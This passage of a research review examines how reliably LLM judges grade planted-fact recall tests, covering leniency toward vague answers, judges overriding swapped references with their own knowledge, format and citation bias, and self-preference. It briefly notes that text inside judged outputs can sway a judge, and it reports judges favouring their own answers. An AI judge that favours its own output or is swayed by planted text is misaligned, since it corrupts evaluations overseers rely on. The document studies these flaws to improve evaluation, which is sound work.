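| Assessor: partial or none | 3.4 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
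| Total | 27.2 | 72.8 | 100 |

The judge and the human assessor agreed on 85% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.65. The judge rejected 95% of the facts that the assessor had not fully found, but accepted only 67% of those the assessor had fully found. A tester who used this judge would probably underestimate how many planted facts the answers contained.

The middle label causes much of this disagreement. GPT-4o used "partial_support" for 18.7% of the pairs, and the assessors used it for 6.6%. If partial support counts as finding the fact, the judge's sensitivity rises to 85% and its specificity falls to 82%. It then finds the fact in 46% of pairs, compared with 42% for the assessors. The judge finds fewer facts overall than the assessors only when partial support counts as a miss, which qualifies Pradeep and colleagues' conclusion that it is somewhat stricter than people. In *AgentJudgeBench*,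 disagreement between judges is also concentrated on the half-credit label. These results are a good reason to leave out the middle label when the question is only whether a fact is present.

The rankings hold up despite these errors because each run's score combines about 300 verdicts on essential nuggets, and a strict judge lowers every run's score. This averaging doesn't help explain why a system missed one particular fact, and Pradeep and colleagues advise against using the automatic method to debug individual answers.

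Only one assessor marked each question, so the study can't compare the judge's 85% agreement with agreement between humans. The 85% would look poor if a second assessor had agreed with the first on 95% of the labels, but good if they had agreed on only 80%.

### Why a judge with high agreement can accept vague answers

*EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge on 25 answers to LoCoMo questions and 25 to LongMemEval questions. Five people, recruited online, marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

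| Benchmark | Agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 98.4% | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| LongMemEval | 99.2% | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini checks answers as reliably as a person. But when penfieldlabs had the same model grade deliberately vague wrong answers to LoCoMo questions, it accepted nearly 63% of them.

Both results can be right, because they come from very different answers. In the LoCoMo check, five people voted on each of 25 answers, and 98.4% agreement means that 123 of the 125 votes matched the judge. A kappa of 0.89 is then possible only if the judge rejected about two of the 25 answers, so the check provides almost no evidence about how the judge handles wrong answers. All five people also gave the same vote on at least 23 of the answers, so few can have been borderline.

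The interval for LoCoMo is wide and should probably be wider. It matches the standard formula for 125 independent votes, but five people who read the same clear answer will nearly always vote the same way, so the sample is closer to 25 independent observations than to 125.

The next table shows how much the choice of answers matters, using a single hypothetical judge that accepts 99% of correct answers. As in the audit, the judge rejects 89% of wrong answers that contain a specific error, such as a wrong name, and 37% of wrong answers that are vague.

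| Correct answers | Specific errors | Vague answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8% | 0% | 98% | 0.88 |
| 92% | 4% | 4% | 96% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 81% | 0.62 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 37% | 0 |

The first row is very close to the LoCoMo result that Hu and colleagues report, and the last row is essentially the audit. The judge is the same in every row.

A small random sample can easily miss a judge's tendency to accept vague, wrong answers. If 4% of a system's answers are vague and wrong, and the judge accepts 63% of those, a sample of 25 answers has a 53% chance of containing none that the judge wrongly accepted.

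Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers that were not written to fool a judge. They sorted the errors in 900 outputs from a small Llama model by type. As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were not specific enough. Their example of an answer that is not specific enough lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", where the reference has Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Many testers would accept that answer, but it was wrong under the human raters' guidelines. The judge's prompt had no instruction to be generous, so the wording of the LoCoMo prompt is probably not the only reason that judges accept vague answers.

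Agreement also varies with the questions and with the model that answers them. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.93 when it judged GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA questions, but at only 0.74 when it judged its own answers to TruthfulQA questions.

A tester who validates a judge on one system's answers therefore can't assume the same agreement for a system that is vague more often. Measuring specificity to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong answers. If only 8% of a system's answers are wrong, people would have to mark around 1,200 random answers to find 100 wrong ones. It takes much less work to write 100 answers with specific errors and 100 vague ones, have people confirm that the fact is missing from each, and report how many of each kind the judge rejects.

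## What happens when the planted fact contradicts what the judge believes?

Testers often plant a false fact so that they can tell when a model answers from memory. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short lists of facts, some of them false, to turn into sentences. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

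In a planted-fact test, the judge would have to accept the planted answer, 2013, even though it is absurd, and reject the true answer, 1620. A judge that relies on its own knowledge does the opposite, so it rejects answers from models that read the text and accepts answers from models that ignored it.

### The swapped-reference test

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues measured how often this happens with 13 judges. They took questions with known answers and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one. For example, one question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and one wrong replacement is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings of answer and reference.

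| Reference | Answer names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Accept |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Reject |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Accept |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Reject |

When Lehmann is the reference, the judge faces the same task as in a test with a false planted fact. An answer that names Lehmann repeats the planted fact, and one that names Buffon comes from the model's memory. The task is easy enough that a program that searched for the name would get all four pairings right.

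Lee and colleagues took their questions from four existing sets: 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. NQ-Open has questions that people typed into Google, PopQA has mostly "who" questions, SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time.

The researchers swapped the references in two main ways. A random swap uses the answer to another question in the same set, as long as it is of the same type, such as a person or a date. For the goalkeeper question, this produced Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might give, such as Lehmann. The researchers kept only swaps that the judges considered wrong, and people checked the swaps and the answers.

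The judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. GPT-5 and two of the Qwen models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All the judges graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, using a prompt that OpenAI had published for another benchmark.

Lee and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for the original and the swapped references:

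accuracy = (matching answers accepted + non-matching answers rejected) ÷ all answers judged

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A gap near zero means the judge follows whichever reference it gets. Each question has one matching and one non-matching answer, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a judge that rejects everything scores 50%.

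### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

The largest drops came from random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns of the table split the accuracy with swapped references into its two halves.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
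| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(The two halves for the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B average 84.5%, slightly below the published 85.2%.)

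GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that contradicted it, so its verdict barely depended on whether the answer matched. If one tested model repeated a false planted fact in 90% of its answers, another did so in 10%, and both otherwise gave the true answer, GPT-4o would score each of them at about 14% with these error rates.

With swapped references, about six in seven of GPT-4o's errors were wrong rejections, which make a tested model's recall look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues describe this pattern as typical, and it also holds for GPT-4.1 and the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B made many wrong rejections and many wrong acceptances, and they accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference.

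The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B mostly made the opposite error. It accepted nearly every answer that matched the planted fact, but also 76% of the true answers it should have rejected. A tested model that always ignored the planted fact and answered from memory could score 76% with this judge.

Random swaps on SciQ are close to a worst case. Lee and colleagues suggest that the drop is large there because models know settled science well. The swaps may also have produced more nonsense on SciQ than on other datasets. Only four of its 1,000 answers are names of people, and many of the rest are ordinary scientific terms with no particular type, so a random swap could replace a term with almost any other. A judge that didn't know the right answer might still reject the resulting sentence because it makes no sense, which would be an error because the sentence matches the reference.

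Plausible swaps are a better guide for most testers, who plant something more believable. With these swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. It accepted 60.5% of the matching answers on SciQ and between 71% and 80% on the other three sets. None of the Llama or Qwen judges lost more than six points on plausible swaps outside SciQ.

### Is the judge's own knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues found out what a judge believes by asking it the question without a reference. When its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. This nearly eliminated the accuracy gap on NQ-Open, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions when the swapped reference matched their own answer.

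On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's own answer. If judges always put their own answer first, they should have done worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. They did about equally well with both, perhaps because they were unsure about these questions, most of which they had presumably got wrong. In some pairs, both answers may also be acceptable. For example, one question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state, and its two references are "separationism" and "secularism". The result is consistent with judges overriding a reference when they are confident, but not with their doing so whenever they disagree.

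Two other comparisons suggest that the gap depends on the judge's confidence. The researchers replaced people's names with those of very famous or very obscure people, chosen by Wikipedia page views. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. For example, a judge is more likely to reject Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man than to reject an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be confident about.

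*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found that judges followed the reference more closely. Five models judged answers to reasoning questions, mostly about business and finance, and the prompt stated that the reference is always correct. When people had edited the references to make them wrong, the judges mostly followed them and rejected many correct answers. This did not happen when the reference came from an unrelated question.

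In both studies, judges were more likely to disregard a reference when it obviously did not belong to the question, as with unrelated references rather than edited ones, or random swaps rather than plausible ones. The finance questions were also hard, so the judges probably had less confidence in their own answers.

GPT-4o sometimes departed from even the edited references. In one reference, the definitions of an annuity and an IRA (an American retirement account) were switched. GPT-4o's output identified the mistake and marked the correct answer as correct, despite the instruction. This was the right assessment of the answer, but it would be a wrong acceptance in a planted-fact test.

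Judges also follow a wrong reference when they have no knowledge that contradicts it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool, such as the ID number a booking site gave to a rental car, which no model can know from training. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. On a third, where the judges had rarely accepted the wrong values before the swap, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points.

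### Firmer instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o as the judge. The first was a firmer instruction to use only the reference, with a warning that it may differ from the judge's own knowledge. The second added worked examples with swapped references. The third asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and the fourth repeated this several times and took a majority vote. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points.

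| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Firmer instruction | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

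The firmer instruction helped in every case, but much more with random swaps than with plausible ones. The worked examples had little effect and made results on plausible swaps worse.

Reasoning reduced the gap for every plausible swap and almost removed it on PopQA. With random swaps, reasoning raised the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points and also made results worse on NQ-Open. To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had been right without reasoning and wrong with it. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. The answer matched the reference, but GPT-4o reasoned that the reference should have been Shere Khan and judged the answer incorrect.

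For a judge like GPT-4o, the best prompt thus depends on the planted fact, because reasoning helps if the fact is false but believable, and hurts if it is bizarre. Combining reasoning with the firmer instruction might work better than either alone, but Lee and colleagues did not try it.

The rest of the prompt also affects the gap. With a grading prompt from an earlier study, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points, more than twice the 34.1 with the firmer instruction. All four remedies kept the labels "correct" and "incorrect", which may lead the judge to consider whether the answer is true. A judge asked whether the response states that Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell has less reason to bring up Shere Khan. That wording is easy to test on the same four pairings.

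### Do more capable judges follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem and that it reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their figures, which are the gaps for random swaps, support this only for increases in size among models that do not reason.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 |
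| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The larger ordinary Qwen models do no better than the smaller ones and often do worse, but the larger reasoning version does much better than the smaller one. GPT-5 has nearly solved this task, with a gap of less than three points on every question set for both kinds of swap. Training a model to reason seems to help in a way that asking GPT-4o to reason does not, although GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other respects.

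GPT-5's remaining errors on SciQ are mostly wrong acceptances. With random swaps, it accepted 8.2% of the true answers that contradicted the reference and wrongly rejected only 1.2% of the answers that matched it. For a tester using a judge like this, crediting a model that answered from its training knowledge is a bigger risk than failing to credit one that recalled the planted fact.

The newest judge in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025. The closest tests of 2026 judges use different tasks, and in one of them the judges relied too heavily on the information they were given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) had judges check answers that cited internet standards. Newer documents had replaced some of the cited ones. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and in some runs also a record that wrongly listed the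 old one as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Without the record | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

In a planted-fact test, this deference to supplied information would be an advantage. However, the judges had to infer from the abstracts that one document replaced another, so they were probably less certain of that than they would be of who Mowgli's enemy is. When Shah and colleagues described the record as an unverified note, three of the four judges went back to catching most of the outdated citations. A tester who wants the judge to follow the reference should therefore present it as authoritative.

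Kochelka and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing a false planted fact, although their judges scored how faithfully a sentence reported the given data and had no swapped reference answer. Their main judge, Kimi K3, scored sentences based on false data 0.049 points lower than those based on true data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was 0.177 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same sentences. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the tested models had a much greater problem with false data.

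Even Kimi favoured true statements. On 648 sentences that people had also scored, it was too generous by 0.35 points when the data were true and by 0.16 when they were false. The gap of about 0.2 points is small on a five-point scale but larger than the 0.049-point effect Kimi was supposed to measure. Telling the judges which data were false did not help. Kimi's scores hardly changed, while DeepSeek became more lenient and agreed less with people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also tried, but were compared with people only on overall agreement.

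These results make a collapse like GPT-4o's look unlikely with a strong current judge, but they do not give its error rate on false planted facts. A tester can measure that with the four pairings. For each of 50 planted facts, the tester writes one answer that states the planted fact and one that states the true fact, then has the judge grade each answer against both references. The right verdicts are known in advance, and the check takes 200 short calls.

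### Inventing people and places

A tester can avoid the conflict by planting facts about people, companies and places that do not exist, because the judge then has no answer of its own. Machlab and Battle did this when they replaced San Francisco with Thornfield Hollow. The tested model can't answer from memory either, so the tester no longer needs a false fact to check that the model is using the text it was given.

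Both the subject of the question and its answer have to be invented. In one of Lee and colleagues' swaps, the question asks for the father of Ramkarpal Singh, and the reference answer changes from Karpal Singh to the little-known Jeong Ji-u. Even if the judge has no information about Jeong Ji-u, it can still have learned who the real father is. If the question is about an invented politician, the judge can't have learned the name of a real father.

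In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) show how to do this on a large scale. They started from 100 Wikipedia introductions with 12 questions each and made ten versions of each text, replacing the real details with invented ones. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the names. Each name had to be pronounceable and suit the kind of thing it named, and related names had to match, such as those of an invented country and its inhabitants. The researchers then searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the names did not already exist.

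Numbers and dates need rules as well. If a text mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures must still add up. Events have to stay in order, and each new value has to be reasonably close to the old one, which rules out a lifespan of 800 years. These rules also help the judge, because even a needle about an invented person can be absurd, and judges overrule absurd references most often.

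In *MemoReason*, a program accepted exact matches and a judge decided the rest. The judge agreed with people on all 200 answers they checked. 200 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of around 1.5%, but even that rate would be far from the results with random swaps. A tester should still check a few answers by hand, since a judge could reject an answer because the invented town it names does not exist.

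Invented names can also make the test harder. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on reasoning questions when the answer depended on invented details, with drops of up to 15.7% on some types of question. Even when the text stated the answer, which is the case closest to a needle test, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 7.0 points.

Part of such a drop is intended, because the model can no longer rely on memory. But some models also did worse on questions whose answer was the same in both versions, and when they failed on the invented text, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Unfamiliar material therefore seems to be harder in itself. Scores on invented needles are fair for comparing two models given the same needles, but they may underestimate how well either model would find a fact about a familiar subject.

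## Which other systematic errors do judges make?

A judge's errors can be mostly in one direction even when it has no reason to disagree with the planted fact. Such errors raise or lower the score and can favour one tested system over another.

### Missed mentions

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a privacy benchmark, provides clear evidence that judges overlook facts. It gave AI agents office tasks such as writing a message to a colleague. For each task, the agent could find four pieces of information that the message needed and four that the recipient should not see, such as the lowest price the company would accept in a negotiation. A GPT-5.2 judge then decided for each piece separately whether the message disclosed it, which makes the benchmark very close to a test with eight planted facts.

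Three office workers checked the judge on the sensitive pieces of information, and it matched their majority verdict 88.0% of the time. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, the judge missed information that the workers found in the message, so Fu and colleagues treat their leakage rates as a lower bound.

The missed cases were reported as about 10%, which is a share of all verdicts, so the judge missed a larger share of the actual leaks. The annotators agreed with each other about 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. Together, these figures imply that the annotators found the information in either about a third or about two-thirds of the cases. Only a third is consistent with the leakage rates, which average no more than 27% for any model. With about 360 verdicts, that means the messages contained roughly 120 leaks. The judge missed 38 of them, so its sensitivity is about 68%, while its specificity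 is about 98%.

Some of the 38 may not be oversights, because the judge decided whether the message disclosed the information, while the annotators decided whether it used the information. An agent that knows about a colleague's delayed promotion could use that knowledge to write a gentler message without mentioning the delay. Asking the annotators and the judge the same question would remove this doubt.

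A judge can also miss a fact when the answer doesn't state it in particular words. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an answer that explained GitHub's filters for code matching public sources. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the relevant requirement as unmet because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure. A judge this strict about wording might reject the paraphrase in which the patent office approves PistachioAI's invention.

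There is little evidence on whether judges miss more mentions in longer outputs. In the TREC evaluation, GPT-4o accepted only 67% of the facts that assessors had fully found in answers of up to 400 words, but the evaluation had no short answers for comparison. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares short and long answers, and its judge was right on 92% of the facts in the short ones and 94% in the long ones. With about 250 facts of each kind, that is a gap of only five facts, so length had no visible effect. However, each long answer covered only about five facts, and an accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from wrong acceptances. A tester could put the same correct sentence into outputs of 50, 500 and 5,000 words and check whether the judge finds it at each length.

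Judges do much worse when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations, with known facts removed. Five families of remedies made the judges stricter or more lenient but not usable. Listing the facts from the consultation and checking each one against the note helped, though much of the problem remained. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and a separate closed verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

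*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of medical chatbots. In 49% to 77% of cases where a judge passed an answer that a clinician had called incomplete, the judge's explanation gave no indication of what was missing. The highest figure came from the coarsest rating scale.

In both studies, the judge wrongly accepts a text that lacks something. People testing for planted facts can avoid most of this difficulty by asking about each fact separately, since they already have the list.

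### Hedged and mixed answers

Some answers contain the planted fact along with something that weakens or contradicts it. *EvalMem* (2026), a tool for finding out why memory systems fail, uses GPT-5-mini to mark answers. Its developers had trained annotators label 120 answers drawn at random from three benchmarks, and the judge agreed on 116. The four disagreements involved three kinds of answer:

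- a long answer with both the right value and irrelevant, outdated details
- a reply to an unanswerable question that hedges and then guesses
- a date in a different form from the reference but for the same period

*EvalMem* doesn't report whether the judge's four errors were accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. The kappa of 0.91 suggests that about 30 of the 120 answers were wrong. If all four errors were wrong acceptances, the judge accepted about one in seven wrong answers, which is much less reassuring than 96.7% agreement.

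Outdated values are a common problem in tests of memory. *EvalMem* includes a benchmark in which facts about a simulated user change, such as the city where the user lives. The tested systems' average accuracy fell from 63.0% to 51.5% when the same question came up again after a change. The benchmark stores the outdated value as a "trap answer" for these questions. A tester could give the judge this value and tell it to accept an answer that presents the value as past but reject one that presents both the old and new values as current.

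Adding a label for mixed answers may not be enough. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges read evidence for and against a claim and could label it as conflicting, but they often chose one side. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 44 claims with conflicting evidence, yet it recognised the conflict in 29 of them when the researchers asked in a fresh prompt whether the evidence pointed both ways. For planted facts, this suggests asking separately whether the answer gives the planted value and whether it also gives another value as correct.

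Hedging can also cause wrong rejections. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used GPT-4o to produce versions of the same answers that expressed certainty, uncertainty, or neither. Judges were less likely to accept an answer when it expressed uncertainty, although its content was the same. "I think PistachioAI received a patent" still states the planted fact, so a judge that rejects it understates the recall of a model that tends to hedge. A sensible instruction for the judge is to ignore expressions of confidence as long as the answer commits to one value. A tester can check whether the instruction works by adding "I think" to answers the judge already accepted.

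When the planted fact itself includes a hedge, the usual error is to accept an answer that drops it. Suppose the planted fact is that PistachioAI is rumoured to have received a patent, and the answer states that it received one. *FACTWASH* (2026) studied this kind of change in the notes that memory systems write about conversations. Of 20 notes that a person had flagged as misleading, a judge with the same instructions missed 14. In its explanations, the judge wrote that the notes preserved the core fact. A more capable judge missed fewer, but still missed some. The test used only two judge models and one set of instructions, so another prompt might do better. If the hedge matters, the tester can treat it as a separate fact with its own verdict.

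### Leniency

Some judges accept too much in general, which gives them a high sensitivity and a low specificity.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, provide enough detail to calculate both. They collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made while citing YouTube videos, and three judges checked each claim against the video's transcript, title and description. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. These judges looked for a model's claim in a source, whereas the judge in a planted-fact test looks for a known fact in a model's output, but both tasks require deciding whether a text contains a statement.

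One annotator labelled 101 of the claims and found 55 supported and 46 unsupported. The table gives each judge's results on those claims.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 of 55 (91%) | 46 of 46 (100%) | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 of 55 (91%) | 45 of 46 (98%) | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52 of 55 (95%) | 39 of 46 (85%) | 0.74 |

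The last column uses a simple model from Thakur and colleagues. They assume that a judge applies the criteria correctly with probability P, and otherwise guesses, with probability L of guessing "correct". Then

sensitivity = P + (1 − P) × L

specificity = P + (1 − P) × (1 − L)

Solving these for L gives

L = (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)]

A value of 0.5 means that the judge is equally likely to make either error, and a higher value means that wrong acceptances are more likely. Grok again made more wrong acceptances (14) than wrong rejections (6) on a second annotator's claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

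Gemini's perfect specificity is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose the sample so that Gemini had accepted about half of the claims, but it accepted more than four in five of the full set. The sample therefore underrepresents the claims Gemini accepted, which gives less chance of finding wrong acceptances.

The same formula gives an L of about 0.14 for the TREC judge and 0.06 for the judge in *CI-Work*, so both lean strongly towards rejection. Leniency therefore depends on the judge and the task, and it can also depend on the type of wrong answer, as with the vague LoCoMo answers in the penfieldlabs audit.

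*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that models were lenient when judging feedback on faulty computer programs, a task very different from checking for planted facts. The judges accepted most of the valid feedback but also much of the invalid feedback, and taking a majority vote did not fix this. The researchers then used human labels to estimate each judge's bias and correct the scores. According to *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a page by AICET, the research group behind the study, this reduced the largest error in any score to 1.2%, about half that of the best voting method. The labels took around 200 hours of work.

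A judge can be too lenient because it stops after finding part of what it is looking for. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, an AI agent had to combine all similar software tests. GPT-5.4, the judge, detected that the agent had combined some of them, missed the rest, and marked the requirement as met. A judge might likewise accept "stout and light beers" for "stout and lager". Checking for stout and lager separately makes this error less likely.

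Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) checked separate points in this way in *BLUEX v2* and still report leniency. They tested 21 models on written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The judge, the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, first turned each official answer into a list of points, then decided whether each response met each point. For a question about muscle contraction, one point was that the answer names the proteins actin and myosin.

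Two people marked 200 of the same decisions as the judge. They agreed with each other 94.5% of the time, and with the judge 89.5% and 87.0% of the time. Santos and colleagues report that the judge's most common error was accepting a wrong answer. They consider this better than rejecting a correct one in a benchmark that ranks models, but leniency raises scores most for the models with the most wrong answers, which brings the scores closer together.

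Their agreement figures raise doubt about whether the judge is lenient. Kappa depends on how often each rater marks a point as met, so those rates can be worked out from the three published kappas (0.82, 0.69 and 0.64), except for whether "met" or "not met" was the more common label. Either the two people marked about 80% of the points as met and the judge 74%, or they marked about 20% as met and the judge 26%. The judge is lenient only in the second case. A 20% rate would be surprisingly low, since even the weakest model scored 4.18 out of 10 on the whole benchmark, although the 11 questions in the sample may have been unusually hard. Publishing the number of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections would show which case is correct.

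### Length, lists and citations

An answer's layout can influence a judge choosing between two answers. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, first looked at cases where people and judges disagreed, to find features that judges favour more than people do. The researchers then took cases where people and the judge agreed, changed one feature at a time, and counted how often the judge's choice changed.

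According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, turning answers into comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of judges' choices on average and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A professional tone reversed 15.4% on average, and technical jargon 8.3%. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's choices. Estimating each feature's effect and subtracting it from the judge's decisions corrected about 31.8% of the shifts.

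*A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) compared answers that had the same content but different formatting. On 30 pairs, four of five judges preferred the version with headings, bullet points or similar markup 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred it 57% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral. Length had a much smaller effect than formatting for every judge, so the large length effect in *Auditing the Judge* may depend on how that study changed the answers.

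Citations can have a similar effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of pairs that were otherwise equivalent. Claude and DeepSeek did so about half the time. Naming a source had more effect than adding evidence without one, so the extra length did not explain the result. In another set of pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with worse citations 50.5% of the time, and an instruction not to reward citations reduced this to 0%.

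These results probably apply only weakly to a yes-or-no check. A slight preference for lists can decide a comparison between two answers with the same content. But a judge with a reference should accept both a plain sentence and a list if both contain the fact, whichever format it prefers. Layout can still matter when the judge is unsure, as with vague answers, but none of these three studies measured that.

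*EvalMem* provides some indirect evidence on whether judges favour long answers. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-4o as the judge changed no system's LoCoMo score by more than 0.6 percentage points. The largest change was for MemoryOS, which writes longer answers. Answer length therefore made little difference to how the two judges' scores compared, though both judges might favour long answers to the same extent.

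A comprehensive list can change an answer's content as well as its format, by adding guesses. To test the effect of format alone, a tester can take 100 labelled answers, have a program add bullet points without changing any words, and run the judge again. If more verdicts change than when the judge is rerun on the original answers, the format is affecting the judge.

Text in the judged output can itself sway a judge, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found on nine benchmarks.

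### Judging one's own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may actually be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

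Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. To separate self-preference from a general liking for some style, Yang and colleagues also had the model compare pairs written by others, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. They calculated

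self-preference = share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times − share in which it chose the target both times

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the target, so its self-preference was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency. It chose its own answer both times in 19.3% of pairs, compared with 42.2% for the target, so its self-preference was −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

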